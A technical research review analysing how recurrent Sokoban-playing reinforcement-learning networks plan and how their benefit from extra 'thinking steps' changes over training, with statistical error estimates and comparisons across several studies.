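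In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues used a stricter definition of search, in which a network generates several possible plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the plan with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC(3,3) does not do this. They saw it replace one plan with another, but did not find several plans in its memory at the same time or any comparison of their values. They also trained a probe to predict the network's own estimate of future reward. With the whole board as input, the probe explained at least 97.7% of the variation in that estimate, but it was probably counting the squares the agent still had to cross. A probe applied to each square separately did much worse, and its output showed no sign of separate values for different plans. They note that the network may still represent such values.

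In their 2025 circuit study, Taufeeque and colleagues examined a level with two equally good routes for a box. Both routes appeared in the path channels at first, and then the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed. They now compare the values in the path channels to the value function of a search algorithm and call the process an analogue of bidirectional search, as Bush and colleagues had proposed.

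The network still compares routes crudely, by which one connects first and most strongly rather than by total length. In a further test, the network started with two half-finished routes in its memory, 13 and 7 squares long, each two squares short of the target. It chose the longer route because that route arrived with a higher value. When the longer route started three squares short instead, the network chose the shorter one. The network usually finds short routes only because they tend to connect first.

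In five levels, Bush and colleagues removed a wall during play, which opened a shorter route for a box. The decoded plan switched to the new route in three levels and kept the old one in the other two. They conjecture that the network treats some routes as complete and stops searching for better ones.

All of these comparisons concern the route of a single box. Solving the levels that require extra thinking steps often depends on which box goes first, and the circuit study does not explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another. It also reports that small, seemingly irrelevant changes to a level, such as moving the agent by one square, can change the plan. The evidence therefore neither establishes nor rules out search in the strict sense, where whole solutions are compared, for the decisions about box order that seem to matter most.

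The gain from thinking steps doesn't show whether the network searches among alternatives or only extends and repairs one plan. Extra ticks would let a network that searches consider more alternatives before it commits to a push, and would let a network that works on one plan extend it further and correct more of its errors. In both cases, decoded plans should become more accurate during the wait, longer corridors should need more steps, and the benefit should level off once there is nothing left to consider or repair. A gain at some point in training is therefore a sign that the network can by then build on its earlier computation.

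## Solve rates at checkpoints over two billion training steps

Taufeeque and colleagues measured how the thinking-step gain changed over a whole training run. They tested checkpoints of their DRC(3,3) on medium and hard levels with between 0 and 16 thinking steps, and defined the gain at each checkpoint as

gain = solve rate with eight thinking steps − solve rate with none.

On medium levels, most of the gain from extra thinking steps was present after 70 million of the two billion training steps. The gain grew slightly until about 200 million steps and then slowly declined. On hard levels it did not decline, but the researchers give conflicting accounts of whether it kept growing.

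### The training run

The network trained on unfiltered levels, playing 256 games at once. In each round it made 20 moves in every game, or 5,120 training steps in total, and the learning algorithm updated the weights once. The run lasted 391,200 rounds, or 2,002,944,000 training steps.

Every checkpoint was tested on the same sets of levels with the same numbers of thinking steps, and none of these levels appeared in training. Any change in the gain between checkpoints must therefore come from a change in the network or from chance.

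The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, fell linearly from 0.0004 to 0.000004 during training. It was at 97% of its starting value after 70 million steps, 90% after 200 million, and about half after a billion, so a million training steps near the end of the run changed the network less than a million near the beginning.

### The first 200 million steps

Seventy million steps are 3.5% of the run, or about 13,700 weight updates. The network learned early to benefit from extra computation, and its baseline solve rate kept improving long afterwards. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024), a summary for general readers, likewise says that the agent benefited greatly from extra thinking time early in training.

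This rules out the possibility that the finished network's gain of 4.64 points built up slowly over two billion steps. It also makes it unlikely that only a highly trained network acquires the benefit. But the 70 million mark is only an upper limit on when most of the gain had appeared. The gain could have emerged gradually over those 70 million steps or within a small part of them. Bush and colleagues' checkpoints are better suited to distinguishing these possibilities because they are more closely spaced.

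Both marks are approximate, since they describe the shape of a plotted curve, and they come from one training set-up. Taufeeque and colleagues found their DRC(3,3) learning curve compatible with that of Guez and colleagues, but they note that the agent in an earlier replication by Chung, Anokhin and Krueger learned considerably more slowly and reached a lower peak. In a run like that one, the gain might well have appeared later.

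The gain measured in a finished network may depend on when its training stopped. Bush and colleagues trained their DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps. If it developed at a similar pace, they tested it near its largest gain on medium levels, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues measured their gain of 4.64 points after a long decline. The two set-ups differ in other ways, such as the size of the step penalty, so the networks may not have developed at the same pace.

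Using eight thinking steps at every checkpoint makes the gains comparable, but eight may not be the best number for every checkpoint. The finished network did best with six. If the best number changed during training, the gain at eight steps could rise or fall even though the largest possible gain stayed the same. Tests with other numbers of thinking steps help check for this, because a real loss of benefit should lower the gain at every number of steps that used to help.

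### How much change could be chance

A network's gain depends partly on which levels happen to be in the test set. The finished network's results on medium levels can be used to estimate this sampling error. The calculation below is not from the papers.

Give each level a score of +1 if the network solves it only with thinking steps, −1 if it solves it only without them, and 0 if the result is the same both times. The gain is the average score. Write b for the share of levels that score +1 and c for the share that score −1. The average is then b − c and the average of the squared scores is b + c, because squaring turns −1 into +1. The variance of a single score is the average square minus the square of the average, and dividing by the number of levels, n, gives the variance of the gain:

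variance of the gain = (b + c − (b − c)²) / n.

For the finished network with six thinking steps, b = 0.0687 and c = 0.0223, so

b + c − (b − c)² = 0.0910 − 0.0022 = 0.0888.

The square root of 0.0888 is 0.298. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is this number divided by the square root of n. For the 50,000 medium levels, it is 0.298 / 223.6 = 0.0013, or 0.13 percentage points.

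The standard error is this small because the network plays the same levels with and without thinking steps. Most levels have the same result in both conditions, so they contribute nothing to the difference. With a separate random sample of 50,000 levels for each condition, the standard error would have been 0.26 points.

Comparing two checkpoints involves two such errors. If they are independent, the standard error of the change is √2 times as large as that of one gain, and a change has to exceed 1.96 of these standard errors to stand out at the usual 95% level. In percentage points:

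| Levels tested | Standard error of one gain | Standard error of a change between checkpoints | Change needed to stand out |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50,000 (medium set) | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.4 |
| 3,332 (hard set) | 0.52 | 0.73 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 1.33 | 2.6 |

These figures are rough. The same levels may benefit from waiting at both checkpoints, in which case the errors partly cancel and the uncertainty in the change is smaller than the table shows. But b and c come from the finished network on medium levels, and thinking steps may change the result on a larger share of hard levels, or of medium levels earlier in training. If b and c were both twice as large on the hard set, the standard error of one gain would be about 0.7 points instead of 0.5.

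### The decline on medium levels

With 50,000 levels, chance in the choice of levels is unlikely to explain the decline after 200 million steps. Chance would rarely produce a fall of half a point between two checkpoints, and it is even less likely to produce one that continues over many. The exact size of the decline is uncertain because Taufeeque and colleagues plot the gain over training but give a number only for the finished network.

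At the end of training, six thinking steps still raised the network's solve rate on medium levels, though by less than earlier in training. The gain was about 35 standard errors above zero.

The gain can decline because waiting helps the network solve fewer levels it would otherwise fail, or because waiting makes it fail more levels it would otherwise solve. The plotted gain can be the same in both cases. Suppose, for illustration, that the gain had once been 5.64 points, one point more than at the end. The newly solved share could have fallen from 7.87% to 6.87% while the newly lost share stayed at 2.23%, or the newly lost share could have risen from 1.23% to 2.23% while the newly solved share stayed at 6.87%.

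If the newly solved share fell, the network may have learned to solve some of those levels without waiting, which would be progress. If the newly lost share rose, waiting must have begun to disrupt solutions that the network finds without it. Taufeeque and colleagues favour an explanation of the first kind, in which the levels become easier for the network and it learns to take the time it needs during play. A breakdown of levels gained and lost at earlier checkpoints, like the one they published for the finished network, would help test this explanation.

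### Conflicting descriptions of the hard levels

In the first version of the paper, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues wrote that the gain on hard levels keeps increasing during training. Taufeeque and colleagues changed this in the main text of the latest version, writing that the gain stabilises after about 200 million steps. They kept the older description in the plot's caption, which still says that the gain "increases for the hard levels" and decreases for medium ones.

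In all the descriptions, the gain on hard levels did not shrink as it did on medium levels. It is harder to tell whether the gain grew after 200 million steps, because the hard set has only a fifteenth as many levels as the medium set. By the calculation above, a one-point rise between two checkpoints could easily be chance. Averaging many checkpoints would give a clearer answer but would not remove all the error, because checkpoints tested on the same levels share some of it. The claim that the gain stabilised is safer, since it does not depend on a small upward trend being real.

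The same problem affects the contrast between the two sets. To show that the gain developed differently on hard and medium levels, the change on one set has to differ clearly from the change on the other. The standard error of that difference combines the errors from both sets:

√(0.19² + 0.73²) ≈ 0.75 points.

Between two given checkpoints, the changes on medium and hard levels would have to differ by about 1.5 points to be distinguishable from noise, and nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the hard levels. The evidence for a decline on medium levels is therefore stronger than the evidence that hard levels changed differently. Testing on more medium levels would barely improve the comparison, and the Boxoban collection has no more hard levels to add.

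A falling learning rate is probably not the main reason the benefit of waiting on hard levels stopped changing much late in training. It could make any measure level off, but the network's baseline solve rate on medium levels was still rising in the second half of the run.

### The smaller DRC(1,1)

Taufeeque and colleagues also tracked how much a DRC(1,1) gained from thinking steps on medium levels during training, and they describe the gain as similar to that of the DRC(3,3). Eight thinking steps give the smaller network only eight more layer applications, compared with 72 for the DRC(3,3). Memory carried between steps is thus enough for a network to learn to benefit from waiting, even if it makes only one pass over the board per step.

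The sizes of the two gains are not directly comparable, however. For the DRC(1,1), Taufeeque and colleagues used

gain = highest solve rate at any number of thinking steps − solve rate with none.

This measure cannot be lower than the gain at eight steps, provided eight is among the numbers tried. Part of the difference can be real, since the network may do better with a different number of thinking steps. But choosing the highest of several measured solve rates also favours rates that are high by chance.

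If a network benefits equally from five different waits and the errors in the measured gains are independent, the highest measured gain will exceed the true gain by 1.16 standard errors on average. That adds about 0.15 points with 50,000 levels, but would add about 1.1 points with 1,000 levels, which is large compared with gains of around 5 points. The real errors are not independent, because all five gains share the same baseline and levels, so the inflation should be smaller than this and is a minor problem on the full medium set.

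Choosing the best wait also affects the shape of the curve. For example, one checkpoint might gain 4 points from four thinking steps and 5 from eight, while a later one gains 5 from four steps but only 3 from eight. The gain at the best wait is 5 points both times, even though the gain at eight steps has fallen. A network that learned to finish its computation sooner could produce this pattern. The DRC(1,1) curve would then look flat, while a curve measured in the same way as the DRC(3,3) curve would decline.

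Researchers could avoid the inflation by choosing the best number of extra thinking steps on half of the medium levels and measuring the gain on the other half. To compare when the two networks' gains change during training, they would also need to report the DRC(1,1)'s gain at a fixed eight steps.

Results from the DRC(1,1) are also less dependable. Its learning curve did not match the one Guez and colleagues published, and it solves fewer levels than the memoryless ResNet. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute this to its having fewer weights, 0.99 million against the ResNet's 3.07 million. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the DRC(3,3) outperforms the ResNet with only 1.29 million weights. The DRC(1,1) results support the claim that the benefit is not limited to the larger DRC(3,3), but they are weak evidence about when the gain should peak or decline.

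### One network out of five

Sampling error does not include differences between training runs. Two networks of the same design start from different random weights and play different games, so they can differ in ability. Taufeeque and colleagues trained five networks of each design, but the DRC(3,3) curve comes from only one.

Testing that one network on more levels cannot make up for this. Let r be the standard deviation of the true gain between training runs. If one network's measured gain serves as an estimate of the average for its design, the typical error is

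√(r² + 0.13²).

If r were one point, this would be 1.01 points, nearly all of it from differences between runs. Estimating r requires more than one run.

The gain may vary less between runs than the solve rates do, because a run that does well without thinking steps will usually do well with them too. Suppose both solve rates have a standard deviation of 2 points between runs and a correlation of 0.9. The standard deviation of the gain is then

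√(2² + 2² − 2 × 0.9 × 2 × 2) ≈ 0.9 points,

still about seven times the sampling error on the medium set. The 2 points and the correlation are both assumptions, but they illustrate how a precise measurement on one network can be a poor estimate for the design.

Taufeeque and colleagues plot the median baseline solve rate of their five runs at each point in training, with a band from the lowest run to the highest. They report "large error bars and large oscillations over time", though this comment directly follows their remark about the DRC(1,1) and may refer mainly to that network. Some of the unevenness comes from sampling, because they calculated these curves on random samples of 1,024 levels. A solve rate of 77% measured on such a sample has a standard error of 1.3 points. If each network had its own sample, the lowest and highest results from five equally good networks would be about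 3 points apart on average.

Oscillations in the solve rate affect the gain less than they affect skill, because an update that lowers the solve rate equally with and without thinking steps leaves the gain unchanged. But an update can also affect one solve rate more than the other, for example by causing the network to make its first push too soon. A small rise or fall in the gain at a single checkpoint is therefore weak evidence of a lasting change, even when there are enough levels to rule out sampling error.

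The choice of network could also influence the shape of the curve. *Trained learned planners*, the page that accompanies the networks released by Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave, lists one run of each design as the best without giving the criterion. If the criterion was the highest final solve rate without thinking steps, it would favour a run whose baseline happened to end high. The gain is the solve rate with thinking steps minus this baseline, so the chosen run's final gain would tend to be low unless its solve rate with thinking steps also happened to be high by a similar amount. The choice could then exaggerate a late decline in the gain, but it would affect the early rise less because it depends on results at the end of training.

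The early appearance of the gain is less likely than the later decline to be specific to one run. Bush and colleagues separately trained a DRC(3,3) and a DRC(9,1) for much less time, and both also benefited from waiting. Neither network trained long enough to show whether the gain later declines.

The research organisation FAR AI has published checkpoints from all five DRC(3,3) runs and the five DRC(1,1) runs in its online repository, *learned-planner*. Testing checkpoints from the other four DRC(3,3) runs on medium levels, with zero and eight thinking steps, would show whether their gains also peak at around 200 million training steps and then decline.

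## Plan readings and solve rates at checkpoints in the first fifty million steps

Taufeeque and colleagues found that most of the benefit of thinking steps was present after 70 million training steps, but their results do not show when it began. Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint of their DRC(3,3) every million steps for the first 50 million steps of a 250-million-step training run. At each checkpoint, they measured the benefit of five thinking steps and decoded plans from the network's memory. The plans and the benefit both appeared early and grew over the same period, but they give no exact starting point for either.

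### Three measures at each checkpoint

Probes trained on the finished network would not work on earlier checkpoints. When the weights change, the memory may store information differently. The right answers change too, because the labels record what the agent goes on to do. Bush and colleagues therefore let each checkpoint play 1,000 unfiltered levels, trained new probes on its memory, and tested them on 500 other episodes. This gave them three measures:

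- The plan score is the macro F1 of the probes for the agent's future steps or for future box pushes.
- The plan improvement is the rise in macro F1 between tick 1 and tick 15 while the agent stands still for five steps, averaged over 1,000 episodes.
- The newly solved share comes from 1,000 medium levels with five thinking steps.

Plan scores rose mostly at the start of training in all three layers. After 50 million steps they were still somewhat below the finished network's scores, which Bush and colleagues take as a sign that the plans keep improving slightly until the end of training. Part of the difference may come from the probes, since the finished network's probes were trained on three times as many episodes. The plan improvement also appeared early.

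Bush and colleagues plotted each checkpoint's plan score against its newly solved share. They report a strong correlation but no coefficient. Plots using plan improvement instead of plan score showed a similar relationship. They conclude that the agent reliably benefits from waiting only once its plans are sufficiently well formed.

### Why a correlation was likely anyway

Almost everything about the network improves during these 50 million steps. The DRC(3,3) of Guez and colleagues solved 80% of unfiltered test levels after 20 million steps. For the slower replication by Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, Anokhin and colleagues report a solve rate of 91.3% after 50 million steps. Any two abilities that grow over this period will correlate across checkpoints, whether or not one depends on the other.

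Suppose two unrelated quantities each rise steadily by 10 units over 50 checkpoints, and each also has random scatter with a standard deviation of 1 unit. The steady rise gives each quantity a variance of about 8.7, and the scatter adds 1. Only the rise is common to both, so the expected correlation is about

8.7 / (8.7 + 1) ≈ 0.9.

Having 50 checkpoints does not help much, because they all come from one training run and each network is a slightly changed copy of the one before.

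The plan score can also rise before the network plans anything. Bush and colleagues' raw-board probes scored only about 0.25 when given a single square, but with the surrounding 3×3 patch they averaged 0.46 for the agent's steps and 0.52 for box pushes. The network's filters carry information about neighbouring squares into each square's memory, so a probe on that memory could score similarly even if the network had computed no route. The raw-board scores come from the finished agent's behaviour and would differ for a weaker player, but an early rise to about 0.5 is still poor evidence of a plan. Retraining the 3×3 raw-board probe at every checkpoint would show when the memory starts to contain more than the immediate surroundings.

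A low probe score early on may also reflect erratic play. During training the agent samples its actions from its policy, which at first spreads probability over several moves. If the checkpoints also sampled their moves, no probe could have predicted those moves well at first, and the score would have risen as the policy concentrated on fewer moves. A shortage of examples is a less likely cause, because the weakest checkpoints produced the most data per episode. The finished agent's episodes average about 36 steps, while an agent that fails a level plays until the limit of 115 to 120 steps.

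### What the improvement between ticks adds

A network can have a high plan score and still gain nothing from waiting, as with the memoryless ResNet, which makes its plan afresh at every step. Plan improvement is more relevant to the benefit of waiting. It compares a checkpoint with itself, using the same weights and probes, so a checkpoint doesn't get a high value just because its plans are easy to read. If a network learned to form plans long before it learned to extend them over several steps, its plan score would rise before its plan improvement, and the benefit of waiting should follow the plan improvement. In this run both measures rose early, so it is hard to tell which one the benefit follows.

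The choice of ticks also weakens the measure. With five thinking steps, a DRC(3,3) makes its first move after tick 18 instead of tick 3. The benefit of waiting is therefore the improvement from tick 3 to tick 18, but Bush and colleagues measured from tick 1 to tick 15. If a checkpoint had a macro F1 of 0.30 at tick 1, reached 0.60 at tick 3 and stayed there, its measured plan improvement would be 0.30, even though waiting had added nothing.

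Subtracting the score at tick 3 from the score at tick 15 would largely solve this problem. It would also avoid readings from the middle of a step, which the probes were not trained on. Bush and colleagues decoded the plan at all 15 ticks, so they could make this comparison without running the network again.

### Ways to separate the explanations

One check is to ask whether plan improvement still goes with the newly solved share among checkpoints of equal skill. A partial correlation estimates this. Write x for plan improvement, y for the newly solved share and z for the baseline solve rate:

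partial correlation = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)),

where r_xy is the ordinary correlation between x and y, and so on. Suppose x and y each have a correlation of 0.95 with z. If their correlation with each other is 0.90, the partial correlation is −0.03, so skill accounts for all of it. If it is 0.95, the partial correlation is 0.49. Both cases would look like a strong correlation in a scatter plot.

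The calculation needs no new experiments, because finding the newly solved levels already requires a test without waiting. Its result would be uncertain, because the three measures may not be linearly related and errors in the baseline solve rate would leave some of the effect of skill in the result.

More training runs would help if they developed at different speeds. If plan improvement appeared after 8 million steps in one run and 20 million in another, and the benefit of waiting appeared at the same times, the match would probably not be a coincidence. But if skill also rose at those times, it would still be unclear whether the benefit came from plan improvement or from skill in general. Runs where skill and plan improvement develop at different times would be the most useful.

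Editing the memory at checkpoints would be a more direct test. In the finished network, Bush and colleagues were able to replace several steps of waiting by writing one correct move into the plan. They could try the same edit at a checkpoint that does not yet benefit from waiting. If the edit made the agent solve the level, the network would already be using plans but could not yet extend them during a wait. If the edit did nothing, the decoded plan probably would not yet guide the agent's moves. At a checkpoint that does benefit, they could write "never" along the missing part of the route throughout the wait. If the benefit depends on the growing plan, it should disappear on that level.

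### How the counting rule affects the apparent start

The newly solved share leaves out levels that the agent solves only without waiting, so using it may make the benefit appear to start too early. If a checkpoint newly solves 20 of 1,000 medium levels after waiting and newly fails 20 others, its newly solved share is 2% but its thinking-step gain is zero.

This kind of reshuffling can even produce a curve that rises during training. A network that solves almost nothing has almost nothing to lose, and as it improves, more levels can change in either direction. Suppose that at every checkpoint, waiting costs the network a fifth of the levels it would have solved and wins it the same number of others:

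| Baseline solve rate | Newly solved share | Newly lost share | Thinking-step gain |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0 points |
| 10% | 2% | 2% | 0 points |
| 30% | 6% | 6% | 0 points |

The newly solved share would then rise with skill, and so with the plan score, even though waiting never helped. If the real gain began later, using this share to date it would give too early a checkpoint. The newly solved share is never smaller than the gain, so it reaches any given size at the same checkpoint or an earlier one.

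A fifth is probably too high for a well-trained network, since the finished DRC(3,3) of Taufeeque and colleagues lost only 3% of the levels it otherwise solved. At that rate and a baseline of 30%, reshuffling would add less than 1 percentage point to the newly solved share. Early checkpoints may lose more, because small changes in memory can more easily change the chosen action when the policy gives several actions similar probabilities. If the checkpoints sampled their actions, they would also solve some failed levels on a second attempt without any waiting.

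The finished network's total solve rate rose when Bush and colleagues gave it extra thinking steps, so the counting rule does not cast doubt on the benefit at that stage. It only makes it uncertain when in training the benefit begins. Plotting the share of levels newly lost next to the share newly solved would show how much of the early rise is real.

### Whether the studies agree on the timing

The three training studies differ in more than how they count levels:

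| | Guez and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues | Bush and colleagues, checkpoint tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of training run | up to 2 billion steps | 2.003 billion steps | 250 million steps |
| When they tested | after training | throughout training | every million steps up to 50 million |
| Cost per step | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Discount per step | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Training steps per weight update | 640 | 5,120 | 320 |
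| What the network sees | 80×80-pixel image | 10×10-pixel image, one pixel per square | 8×8 grid, one of seven labels per square |
| Test levels | 5,000 medium | 50,000 medium and 3,332 hard | 1,000 medium |
| Thinking steps | up to 10 | up to 16, with 8 used for the gain | 5 |
| What they counted | solve rate at each wait | thinking-step gain | newly solved share |

Only two of the studies address timing. Their results are compatible, since a network that started to benefit after 10 million steps and had most of its gain after 60 million would fit both. But the results describe different events, and Bush and colleagues' checkpoints stop too early to show how much of the eventual benefit was already present.

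A training step also represents a different amount of learning in each run. Taufeeque and colleagues' network had made about 13,700 weight updates by 70 million steps. Bush and colleagues' network, which updated every 320 steps, had made that many after 4.4 million steps and about 156,000 after 50 million. Counting updates is no fairer than counting steps, because each of the latter network's updates used a sixteenth as much experience and was therefore noisier. The runs support only the rough conclusion that the benefit appears within tens of millions of steps, not hundreds of millions.

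The tenfold difference in step penalty between the two set-ups probably matters less than its size suggests. If an agent that would finish a level in 30 steps takes five more, the discounted value of the final reward of 10 falls from 4.01 to 3.44, a loss of 0.57. The five extra steps add a discounted penalty of only 0.02 at 0.01 per step, or 0.19 at 0.1 per step. The delay therefore lowers the discounted return by 0.59 in one set-up and by 0.76, about 30% more, in the other.

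The network's input could have a larger effect in the first few million steps. Bush and colleagues' network receives a label for each square, such as "wall" or "box on a target", so it does not have to learn what the colours mean. This may have let it start planning sooner.

### Two other designs after 100 million steps

Bush and colleagues also tested two other designs. The DRC(9,1) solved an additional 5.3% of medium levels when it waited, and the DRC(1,9) solved an additional 0.8%. If these figures count only newly solved levels, as the checkpoint figures do, the DRC(1,9) may have gained nothing, since losing eight other levels out of 1,000 would cancel its benefit. The DRC(9,1) would have to lose 53. If it lost levels in the same proportion to those it won as the finished network of Taufeeque and colleagues did, its net gain would still be about 3.6 points. A network with nine layers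 and no repeated ticks can therefore very likely benefit from waiting by 100 million training steps.

The DRC(1,9)'s decoded plans became more accurate over the 45 ticks of the five thinking steps, yet it solved hardly any additional levels. Better plans during a wait are evidently not enough for a sizeable benefit. One possible reason is that the DRC(1,9) runs nine ticks before its first move even without waiting, so much of the improvement may happen in time to be useful anyway. In levels where Bush and colleagues compared the designs, the DRC(9,1) took more steps to arrive at a plan than the DRC(1,9) or the DRC(3,3), so it had more left to work out when it would normally have started moving. The DRC(1,9) is also the weaker player, and its plans may improve without becoming good enough to solve medium levels.

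### Carried and reset memory after 50 million steps

The 2026 experiments of Anokhin and colleagues show how far networks can learn to build on earlier computation in 50 million steps, the same length of training that the checkpoints of Bush and colleagues cover. These are the average solve rates of their networks with carried and reset memory on 1,000 unfiltered test levels, over three runs each, for the smallest and largest of their three computation budgets:

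| Layers | Small budget, carried | Small budget, reset | Large budget, carried | Large budget, reset |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 86.0% | 3.2% | 96.2% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 91.9% | 30.5% | 98.5% | 52.9% |
| 4 | 92.7% | 59.6% | 98.7% | 78.5% |
| 8 | 86.1% | 74.6% | 95.7% | 92.0% |
| 16 | 79.0% | 73.2% | 88.6% | 93.0% |

The one-layer networks show most clearly that a network can come to depend heavily on carried memory within 50 million training steps. With its memory reset, a one-layer network has to choose each move from what a single layer can compute about the current board. After training, no such network solved even 5% of levels on average, including the one at the large budget, which had 58 modules working in parallel. One-layer networks with carried memory solved 86% or more, so nearly all of their skill must come from computation in earlier steps.

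Deeper networks depend less on memory carried between steps. With 16 layers and the large budget, networks with reset memory did better than those that kept it, perhaps because training through many steps and many layers at once is difficult. A DRC(3,3) applies nine layers per step but reuses the weights of three, so its place in this table is unclear. The comparison is between separately trained networks, so it does not show how much any one of them would lose without its memory. Wiping the memory of the DRC(3,3) checkpoints at every step would show when in training that network starts to rely on it.

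Anokhin and colleagues also decoded plans from four of their large-budget networks, using 906 test levels that all four could solve. Each probe predicted a direction only when its confidence passed a threshold, set so that about 93% of its predictions were right. They then counted how many of the agent's future moves each probe found. At the first step, the four-layer network had a more complete plan than the two-layer network. The two-layer network caught up over the next few steps, and both solved almost the same share of levels. A one-layer network also narrowed the gap with an eight-layer network but didn't close it.

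The agents were moving during this test, and plans may become easier to read as a level progresses. That should affect shallow and deep networks alike, so it does not easily explain why the shallow ones caught up. The shallow networks seem to have continued their planning from one step to the next, which a network must be able to do to benefit from thinking steps. Anokhin and colleagues did not test their agents with thinking steps. Since their networks make only one pass per step, such a test would show whether those with the least complete plans at the first step gain the most.

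## Comparing the gain with overall skill

The gain from thinking steps rises with overall skill only early in training. In the DRC(3,3) that Taufeeque and colleagues tested over two billion training steps, the gain on medium levels and the baseline solve rate both rose at first. After about 200 million steps, the network kept getting better at medium levels, but thinking steps added fewer percentage points to its solve rate there, while the gain on hard levels did not shrink.

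Adjusted for solve rate, the benefit of waiting may have stayed about the same from 200 million steps to the end of training. A network that fails half of all levels has more room to improve than one that fails a quarter, so a smaller gain in percentage points does not necessarily mean that waiting became less useful.

### Skill over the training run

Taufeeque and colleagues report solve rates without thinking steps at four points in training, both for the DRC(3,3) whose gain they plotted and for their memoryless ResNet:

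| Training steps | DRC(3,3), unfiltered | DRC(3,3), medium | ResNet, unfiltered | ResNet, medium |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 million | 95.4% | 47.9% | 87.8% | 18.6% |
| 500 million | 97.9% | 66.6% | 93.1% | 39.7% |
| 1 billion | 99.2% | 70.4% | 95.4% | 50.0% |
| 2 billion | 99.3% | 76.6% | 97.9% | 59.4% |

At the end of training the DRC(3,3) also solved 42.8% of hard levels.

At 100 million steps, when most of the gain on medium levels was already present, the DRC(3,3) still failed 52.1% of those levels.

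Medium levels are the better measure of skill late in the run, since they leave room for improvement and the gain was falling on those same levels. Between one and two billion steps, the solve rate on medium levels rose by 6.2 points, or about 3,100 levels out of 50,000. On unfiltered levels it rose by 0.1 points, which is one level in a test set of 1,000. The average return, meaning the total reward per level, rose from 3.40 to 4.52 on medium levels but only from 10.47 to 10.52 on unfiltered ones. The unfiltered results alone would suggest that skill had barely changed while the gain shrank.

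### Three scales for the same gain

Six thinking steps raise the finished network's solve rate on medium levels from 76.6% to 81.3%. Taufeeque and colleagues report this gain only in percentage points (4.7). The figures on other scales below are new calculations from their solve rates.

One alternative is to divide the gain by the share of levels that the network fails without waiting:

4.7 / 23.4 ≈ 20%.

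Waiting thus reduces failures by a fifth, after subtracting the levels it causes the network to lose. At 100 million steps, the network failed 52.1% of medium levels, so the gain would have to be 10.5 points to remove the same share.

Another alternative uses odds, the number of levels solved for each level failed. If p is the solve rate, the odds are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

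log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A solve rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, higher rates have positive log-odds and lower rates negative ones. For the finished network,

without thinking steps: ln(0.766 / 0.234) ≈ 1.19

with six thinking steps: ln(0.813 / 0.187) ≈ 1.47

The gain is about 0.28. Equivalently, waiting multiplies the odds by 1.33, from 3.27 levels solved per failure to 4.35.

Suppose that waiting had multiplied the odds by the same 1.33 at 100 million steps. The baseline odds were then 0.479 / 0.521 = 0.92, and waiting would have raised them to 1.22. That corresponds to a solve rate of 1.22 / 2.22 = 55.0%, a gain of 7.1 points. The same calculation for the other checkpoints gives the last column of this table:

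| Training steps | Baseline, medium levels | Gain if the share of failures removed was constant | Gain if the log-odds shift was constant |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 million | 47.9% | 10.5 points | 7.1 points |
| 500 million | 66.6% | 6.7 points | 6.0 points |
| 1 billion | 70.4% | 5.9 points | 5.6 points |
| 2 billion | 76.6% | 4.7 points | 4.7 points |

The values in both columns fall, even though each column holds the benefit constant on its own scale. We should therefore expect the gain in percentage points to fall as a network gets better at the test levels, even if it benefits from waiting as much as before.

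The choice of scale can even reverse the direction of a trend. If the gain had been 5.0 points at 500 million steps, it would have fallen slightly to 4.7 by the end of training. But it would have risen from 15% to 20% as a share of failures, and from 0.23 to 0.28 in log-odds. It would then be equally justified to say that the network came to benefit less from waiting or more.

### How a constant benefit can fall on medium levels and rise on hard ones

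In a simplified picture, the network solves every level up to some limit of difficulty and fails the rest, and extra thinking steps raise that limit by a fixed amount. The gain is then the share of levels between the old limit and the new one. If most levels are of middling difficulty, the gain is largest when the limit is in that middle range. Weak and strong networks both gain little because few levels are just beyond their limits.

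A constant shift in log-odds corresponds to one particular bell-shaped spread of difficulties. For a small shift s and a baseline solve rate p, the gain is approximately

gain ≈ s × p × (1 − p).

The product p × (1 − p) peaks at 0.25 when the solve rate p is 50%, and falls to 0.18 at 76.6% and 0.16 at 20%. A network's gain should grow as its baseline solve rate rises towards 50% and shrink as the baseline rises further.

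On medium levels, the DRC(3,3) was already near 50% after 100 million steps, so almost all of its later progress took it further above 50%. On hard levels, it was still below 50% at the end of training, at 42.8%. If its baseline on hard levels was 20% early in the run, the same shift in log-odds would have given a gain of 4.9 points then and 7.0 points at the end.

The 20% figure is a reasonable assumption. At the end of training, the network's odds of solving a medium level were 4.4 times its odds of solving a hard one. If that ratio was the same at 100 million steps, the network solved about 17% of hard levels at that point.

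The published solve rates somewhat support treating the gap between two level sets as constant in log-odds. The gap between unfiltered and medium levels ranges from 69 percentage points for the ResNet at 100 million steps to 23 for the finished DRC(3,3). In log-odds, it stays between 3.0 and 3.5 at six of the eight checkpoints in the table of baselines. It is 4.0 and 3.8 for the DRC(3,3) at one and two billion steps, but these values depend on only eight and seven failures among the unfiltered test levels, so chance could easily move them by several tenths.

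The hard levels also help to choose between the scales. If waiting had always removed 20% of failures, the gain on hard levels would have fallen from 16 percentage points, when the baseline solve rate was 20%, to 11.5 at the end of training, which conflicts with every published description of the hard-level curve. A constant gain in percentage points conflicts with the decline on medium levels. A constant shift in log-odds fits both curves, so the gain could fall on medium levels and rise on hard levels even if the underlying benefit never changed.

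It could also explain why the researchers described the hard-level curve once as still increasing and later as stable. If the constant ratio of 4.4 is used to estimate the missing baselines, the predicted gains on hard levels are 4.5 points at 100 million steps, 6.4 at 500 million, 6.7 at one billion and 7.0 at two billion. Most of the rise comes before 500 million steps. The last 0.6 points are spread over the next 1.5 billion, and a change that small between two checkpoints is well within sampling error for 3,332 levels.

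### Limits of the calculation

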